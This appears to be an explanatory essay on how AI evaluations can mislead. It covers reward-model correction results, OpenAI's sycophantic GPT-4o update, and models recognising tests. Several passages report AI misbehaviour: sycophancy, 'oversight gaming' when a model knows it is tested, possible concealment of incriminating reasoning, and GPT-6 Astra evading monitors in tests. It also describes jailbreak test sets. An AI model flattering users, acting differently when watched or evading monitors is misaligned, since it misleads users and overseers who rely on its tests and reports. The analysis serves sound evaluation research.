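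| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

Most of the improvement came from correcting the reward model in some way, and ImplicitRM added a little more. The pattern was similar when the reward models were used to train policies. On HarmBench, a safety test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.838 when trained with the uncorrected reward model, 0.906 with the best competing method and 0.926 with ImplicitRM.

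Correction helped most when users rarely reacted. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the uncorrected model was about 0.65 when users reacted to 10% of the answers they liked, and about 0.10 when they reacted to 90%.

Real users may behave less conveniently. Wang and colleagues assume that copying always means approval, and they acknowledge that people sometimes click by mistake.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

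The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

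The update did well on OpenAI's standard test sets and in A/B tests with a small number of users. But none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

The company released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

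Selection may have contributed, since people who rate answers may differ from those who don't. OpenAI's account contains no figures on who rated answers or how often, so nobody outside the company can estimate the effect.

But the A/B tests covered the behaviour that caused the trouble. Users in those tests saw the new version's own answers, and OpenAI's A/B tests measure side-by-side preferences and patterns of use as well as voluntary ratings. Judging more samples of the same answers in the same way would probably have strengthened the case for release.

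The judgements lacked information about the longer term. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Faulty judgements, and the decision to give them more weight, therefore explain more of this episode than selection does. OpenAI's primary reward signal had apparently penalised sycophancy well enough before the update, so the company already had better evidence when it reduced that signal's influence.

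OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI reports significant progress in reducing sycophancy in its GPT-5 system card. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns, but the next fault may be one that nobody thought to test for.

### When the model recognises a test

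Tests are also less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often could. According to Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it classifies as real use and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 0.1% of test tasks. If the next version recognises 99% of tests, they will see it in 0.01%. The new version would look ten times safer, although both versions misbehave in about 1% of real tasks.

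More awareness of being tested doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in tests. The GPT-6 Astra card uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI measures both from the model's written reasoning, so a model that recognises a test without writing about it would not be counted. Mowshowitz believes GPT-6 Astra already did this. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

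The choice of test cases can distort comparisons even if the model recognises nothing. OpenAI built some of its safety tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) from attacks on past models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 5% of prompts, with unrelated failures. On a test made entirely of the old model's failures, the old model would score zero and the new one 95%. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use, and says it expected earlier models to do worse on the jailbreaks. For half of the jailbreak prompts, it used an attacking model that was not used to create GPT-6 Astra's training data. This tests whether GPT-6 Astra's defences extend to a new attacker, but the comparison still favours it over the earlier models, which the prompts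 were designed to defeat.

OpenAI also tests for one kind of good behaviour that a policy might avoid: answering harmless requests without unnecessary warnings. GPT-6 Astra refused such requests or added such warnings less than its predecessors. Anthropic's early policies would presumably have done badly on this test. The test can detect unnecessary refusals because the evaluators chose requests that deserved an answer.

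A language model can recognise a test only from its input, so tests that closely copy real tasks should be harder to recognise. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. In that simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Astra was also less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags relied partly on that reasoning, some of the reduction could reflect better concealment.

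OpenAI now also monitors GPT-6 Astra for misbehaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools. This needs no artificial test, but if people review only the cases the monitor flags, the problem of selective labels returns. Misbehaviour the monitor misses would look the same in the records as good behaviour. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors in tests, the model sometimes succeeded, and OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better at evasion in some tests.
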